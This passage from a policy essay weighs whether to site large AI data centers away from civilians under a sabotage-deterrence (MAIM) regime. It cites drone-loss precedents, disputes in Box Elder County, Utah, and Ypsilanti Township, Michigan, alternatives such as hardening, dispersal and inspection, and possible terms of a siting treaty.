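The best evidence on this question comes from attacks on unmanned aircraft, which also destroy expensive machines without killing anyone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. The players responded with less force when they had lost a drone. Other scholars have argued that drones make governments more willing to start operations. This combination resembles the tradeoff in the worked example, where force is used more often but each use is less likely to escalate.

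In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that a general had told him it would kill about 150 people, which was "not proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. US officials told reporters that the military had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead. If Trump's account is accurate, the expected deaths restrained him, as the usability objection assumes. But he also limited his response partly because Iran's attack had killed no one, as supporters of remote siting would hope.

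In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States responded with airstrikes that killed about 25 people in the militia it blamed. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. The missiles injured more than 100 people but killed nobody, and Trump did not order a military response, even though the attack was much larger than the one in December. The absence of deaths may have contributed to that decision, but both governments had other reasons for what they did, including a wish to avoid a full-scale war, so these events can't show how much difference the deaths made.

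An attack on a major training campus would be harder to overlook than the loss of a drone, because it would hit the victim's own territory and the machines could be worth several hundred times as much. The drone cases make it plausible that striking an empty site is less likely to start a war than striking a city. They don't show that the risk per strike would fall by four fifths, the drop needed in the worked example to offset a fivefold increase in strikes.

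## Who would have to agree, and what else could protect civilians?

The governments that approve data centers and the companies that build them would have to agree to remote siting and, in practice, so would the rural communities nearby. A government could start alone, because moving a data center away from a city protects the city's residents whatever a rival does. But companies gain little from moving, and a government that fears an attack may prefer to leave its computers among civilians. Among the alternatives, resilience does the most to keep services running, and inspection does the most to prevent a strike on the wrong building, though rivals would have to let the inspectors in.

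### Who gains from moving

Building a data center in the countryside protects the people who would otherwise have lived next to it in a city, but it doesn't make the company's machines any safer, and those people don't pay the company for the benefit. Waiting a year for a power line could cost the owner of a gigawatt campus billions of dollars. Companies will therefore build in remote places when they find power there, as many now do, and near cities when they don't, unless a government orders or pays them to do otherwise.

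Governments have more mixed incentives. If the prospect of killing civilians makes a rival hesitate, a campus in a suburb gets some protection from its location. The law of war forbids using people as shields, but a government can get much the same effect by doing nothing, because companies have already put large campuses in and around cities for their own reasons. The temptation to leave them there is greatest for the country that leads in AI and has the most to lose from sabotage, which is currently the United States, home to the five largest campuses. But a government that knowingly leaves a likely target in a city risks the lives of its own voters.

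Moving data centers away from cities can protect a country's civilians even if its rivals don't do the same. Arms limits usually have to be mutual, because a country that scraps its missiles alone is weaker than before. But if the United States moved its largest campuses and China did not, Americans near the old sites would still be safer from blast and debris. The United States would lose time during the move, and perhaps some deterrence, since a strike that kills few people is easier to order.

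China would also try to work out why the Americans had moved their data centers. It might conclude that they accepted being vulnerable and wanted any conflict to stay small, as MAIM's proponents hope, or that they expected an attack because they were planning the kind of project that would provoke one. Cold War strategists worried about a similar problem with civil defense, because evacuating a city can look like preparation for war. A new campus in the countryside is unlikely to cause much alarm, since it takes years to build and has an obvious commercial explanation. A sudden order to empty the urban sites would be more worrying. This is a good reason for both governments to move their sites under the same published rule, so that neither has to guess the other's motives.

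### What rural communities hear

In Box Elder County, Utah, supporters of a huge data center campus called the Stratos Project have often cited national security. The developer, the television investor Kevin O'Leary, promoted it in a hat reading "Utah National Security" and spoke of a race with China, according to KUER's *Why ‘Utah National Security’ is a big data center talking point* (2026). Joel Ferry, who heads the state's natural resources department and lives in the county, told Utah Business (2026) that the project was part of a "new race" with foreign adversaries. The planned site was originally about 40,000 acres (160 square kilometers) but was later cut by half. KSL's *A look at what's inside and around Box Elder County's proposed Stratos* reports that Howell, a farming town beside it, has fewer than 250 people. The site therefore fits the MAIM advice to build away from cities very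 well.

The neighbors had little time to consider the project. County commissioners say they learned of it on March 25, 2026, and they held their first public meeting on April 22, according to a FOX 13 timeline. Two days later, Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that promotes economic development and military projects, approved the project area. KSL's *Cox backs Box Elder County data center proposal* reports that the commissioners, annoyed that nobody had kept them informed, postponed their own decision. They approved an agreement with the authority on May 4. Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* argues that because the authority was involved, the county was no longer an ordinary regulator with a zoning veto.

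The Utah Governor's Office promises private investment, tax revenue, thousands of construction jobs, permanent careers and money for public infrastructure in its *FAQ on Stratos Project*. At a county meeting, a speaker for the project said it would "strengthen our military for years to come", according to WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. Residents have mostly raised concerns about water, air quality, heat and the Great Salt Lake. There seems to be no public record that any official warned them the site's military importance might also make it a target.

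Military risk is similarly absent from most other local disputes. In Stokes County, North Carolina, commissioners rezoned about 1,845 acres for a data center in January 2026. Residents objected to noise and environmental damage, according to Darbro, and an organization sued the county. *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026) describes a conservative county with a rich archaeological history where opposition has stalled the project despite the promised taxes. Voters in Festus, Missouri, a small town near St. Louis, removed four council members over their support for a $6 billion data center, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular — and could be a tipping point* (2026). *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) finds that the dispute cuts across party lines.

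The clear exception is Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, a suburban community of more than 50,000 people near Ann Arbor. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing center there. In March 2026 the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, told its trustees that the project had put "a big bulls eye target on this entire township". He cited Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers earlier that month, according to 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter*. On March 31 the trustees passed a resolution opposing the center anywhere in the township. The resolution called the center a "Tier 1" high value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Dingell (2026), the area's member of Congress, repeated the label in a letter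 criticizing the university's lack of openness.

The university's spokesperson told The Sun Times News (2026) that the center would not be a nuclear weapons facility or handle hazardous materials. But Los Alamos had confirmed in January that it would use the computers for nuclear weapons research. Both statements can be true, and an enemy might care more about the research than about whether the building contained anything radioactive.

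The township could do little to stop the project. The university is exempt from local zoning and pays no property tax, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. In April, the local water utility agreed to a 12-month moratorium on serving data centers. In August, the township paused major new electrical infrastructure for 180 days, which 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* calls a delaying tactic. The university's regents approved the center in November by seven votes to one.

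Brenda Stumbo, the township supervisor, argued that such a target belonged in a more secure location, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township to vote on resolution opposing Los Alamos facility* (2026). Her argument is close to the MAIM advice, but a place like Howell might be the next site considered. A hazard can easily be moved toward people with less influence. The previous August, for example, the township's own trustees had asked the university to move the project from a riverside site to one near West Willow, a neighborhood with well above-average exposure to pollution.

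Ypsilanti is weak evidence about how people would react to an ordinary commercial campus, because the link to nuclear weapons made the danger easy to imagine. But it suggests a difficulty with making remote siting public policy. Developers can move to the countryside for power without mentioning missiles, but a government that required them to move because of missiles would have to explain why, and rural residents could then make the same objection as Winters. Keeping the reason from residents might make remote siting easier, but their consent would then mean little. A fair policy would tell them about the risk before they voted and pay for shelters, emergency services and backup power.

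### Burying or hardening the sites

An owner could protect civilians without moving the data center by putting chips underground, thickening the walls or surrounding the campus with air defenses, so that an attack did less damage. But a buried campus would still need cooling equipment and transformers above ground, and an attacker could destroy those instead.

Hardening a data center could keep its services running through a small drone attack. It would do less to protect people nearby, whose buildings don't have thick walls. It might also lead an attacker to choose a larger weapon, which could do more harm to civilians in a city.

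The MAIM proposal opposes hardening mainly because of its effect on stability. If rivals expect that they won't be able to stop a project once its site is hardened, they may try to stop it before the work is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a government hardened its sites while refusing transparency and negotiation, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. An owner might have innocent reasons for hardening a site, such as protecting it from attacks like those in the Gulf in 2026, but a rival couldn't easily tell whether the reasons were innocent. Protection against small drones seems less provocative than a bunker meant to survive the most powerful conventional weapons.

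### Spreading computing over many sites

Dispersal reduces what an attacker gains from each strike, but it also puts more communities at risk. Suppose a rival wants to destroy 80 percent of a gigawatt of computing, and 500 people live close enough to each site to be in danger. If all the chips are on one campus, the attack endangers 500 people. If the owner divides the chips equally among 20 sites, the rival has to hit 16 sites and endangers 8,000 people. Dispersal therefore protects neighbors only if it discourages the attack altogether or if the smaller sites are in much emptier places. Users are better off in either case, provided the surviving sites can take over their services.

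The effect of dispersal on stability is disputed. An attacker that needs to hit many sites has more reason not to attack, which is why Mazarr includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure among ways to discourage a first strike. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a balance based on threats of sabotage stays stable only while each side can see the other's projects and interfere with them, and dispersal makes both harder. A government that can't find its rival's most dangerous project might relax or assume the worst.

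### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller propose to deter conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, covers the transition to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It also calls for ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

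Mazarr, also at RAND, describes a similar strategy in more detail and calls it Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and offer some transparency to make the promise believable. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would prepare its infrastructure and population for disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

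Resilience is probably the most useful alternative for civilians far from a data center. A hospital that has practiced working without its usual software copes better when a missile strike, a storm or a programming error takes that software down. For people next door to the data center, resilience helps only if it prevents the attack or includes protections such as shelters.

Whether making training programs resilient would prevent a war depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and to affect some fields long before others, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated AI research could carry one country far ahead of the others. If they are right, nobody could stop a resilient training program, and the comparison with the Cold War would fail. Protecting missiles discourages attack because their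 owner can still retaliate, but protecting a training run may just allow it to finish. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment, and that leaders might act rashly if they merely believed one was close.

A government could reduce this conflict by making public services resilient without making AI training resilient too. For example, it could pay for hospitals and banks to keep backups on ordinary servers while leaving the largest training campuses vulnerable. MAIM's proponents would have little reason to object. This would not fully separate the two, because spare AI chips that can run a public service can usually do some training as well.

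### Striking the wrong site

Building data centers away from homes does nothing to ensure that an attacker chooses the right target. Jason Ross Arnold, a guest commentator in AI Frontiers, gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Governments can count chips and data centers, but those counts may be a poor measure of progress if the important advance is a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had needed much less computing than its American counterparts. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to understand it in time. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American developers of advanced models, several of which work at many locations. Spying can itself cause a crisis, and a government may spread false information about its own progress.

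Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI development. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, but Arnold doubts that either country could do so accurately and in time.

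Even fairly good intelligence may not be enough to keep a government from striking harmless campuses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 50 large campuses, and one is running a project that its rival cannot accept. The rival's analysts have a 90 percent chance of identifying that campus, but also a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other 49. On average they would suspect 0.9 dangerous campuses and 4.9 harmless ones, so only about one suspected campus in six would be dangerous. If inspections cut the rate of false suspicion to 1 percent, about two in three would be dangerous. A government that struck every suspected campus would still often hit a harmless one. Remote siting would only reduce the number of neighbors killed in each mistaken strike.

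Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the problem Arnold identifies would arise in any race to superintelligence, because governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor information could then push them into a hasty attack. MAIM's verification measures, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, are meant to improve that information. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments won't accept inspection without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

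They are right that bad intelligence would be dangerous under any policy. But a false suspicion destroys a data center only if a government is prepared to act on it, and MAIM calls for governments to be prepared. The threats would also come before reliable inspection, so the risk of hitting the wrong site would be highest at the beginning.

### What a draft treaty says about location

Researchers at MIRI have written the most detailed proposal for inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs. Members would have 120 days to move almost all AI chips into facilities they declare to an international body. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips,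 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also submit a register of each cluster's location and chips and update it at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors would start by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, this would require physical access to the machines. Chips that could prove remotely what they were doing might take another two to five years to develop, according to the estimate the researchers considered most relevant in 2025.

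Almost all of the draft's rules about where to keep AI chips are meant to help inspectors. Members should keep the chips apart from unrelated computers and avoid spreading them over too many places to monitor. Inspectors should be able to reach them quickly, for example within 12 hours from an international airport. Scher and colleagues add that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a member breaks the agreement. The rule on unrelated computers could also protect civilians, since a bank's servers would no longer be in a building that another government might want to shut down.

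The researchers considered requiring data centers to be away from population centers but decided against it. They thought members could probably shut one down without much harm to its surroundings, and they noted that many modern data centers are already near cities. Their first reason is sound if the owner cooperates or someone cuts the power, but weaker if the owner refuses and the coalition uses missiles. They acknowledge that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the danger the centers could pose.

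Such inspections would do more than distance to prevent a mistaken attack, and they would make each government more confident about what the other was doing. But they would also expose commercial secrets and require more cooperation than exists now. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement is lacking.

### Terms of a siting agreement

An agreement limited to location would be much less ambitious, though no government appears to have proposed one. It would first have to define which facilities it covered. A threshold of 16 chips would be far too low, because it would include university clusters that nobody would attack. Scher and colleagues consider sites with more computing power than 100,000 H100s hard to hide. Colossus 1 has about 1.5 kilowatts of power per chip, and at that ratio 100,000 chips would need roughly 150 megawatts. A threshold near that level would cover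 the campuses that rivals fear most, and analysts could check whether a site exceeded it by looking at the cooling equipment.

The rule would have to apply regardless of what an owner said the chips were for, since the same chips can train models and serve users. It should treat neighboring buildings as one site, so that owners couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a campus into 140-megawatt pieces. It should also cover any power plant built for the campus.

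A limit on the number of people nearby would work better than a minimum distance from a "city", because governments define that word differently. The limit might be 2,000 people within 5 kilometers of any important equipment, with a looser limit out to 20 kilometers. Meta's Louisiana campus would meet the 5-kilometer limit, with an estimated 1,100 people nearby, but Colossus 2 has around 40,000 near its power plant and would not. These limits are illustrative, and negotiators would need to base the actual ones on how far weapons miss their targets and how far debris falls. Small, crowded countries such as Bahrain would need an exception, perhaps one requiring them to use the least populated practical site. The agreement should also keep sites within reach of inspectors, which rules out the most inaccessible deserts.

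Closing every existing campus that failed the siting rule would waste tens of billions of dollars. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so the agreement could let owners keep using their current chips but forbid them to install new ones at crowded sites after a certain date. The most advanced computing would then move over five years or so, without anyone demolishing a working data center. Owners would still lose money on buildings and grid connections, and governments might have to compensate them.

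To keep people from settling nearby afterward, owners would have to buy the surrounding land or easements on it, and local governments would have to refuse to permit homes farther out. Those governments would want compensation for the lost growth. Recounting nearby residents every few years, including workers in temporary housing, would show whether a town was forming.

Verification would be the easiest part of an agreement. Satellites can photograph data center campuses and houses, so neither government would need to enter the other's buildings or learn what its chips were doing. A yearly list of covered sites would reveal little that a capable intelligence service didn't already know. If a country broke the rule, others would notice during construction and could object years before the site opened.

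The hardest term to agree on would be a promise not to attack the sites. Without one, each government would be making its own sites easier to strike, and all it would get in return is a similar risk for its rival. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar promise for all AI data centers would suit Mazarr's strategy, but it would remove the threat that MAIM depends on. MAIM's supporters might accept a narrower promise that protected sites only after inspectors had confirmed that they did nothing but serve users. That would give owners a reason to admit inspectors, and it would protect both the people who rely on those sites and the people who live beside them.
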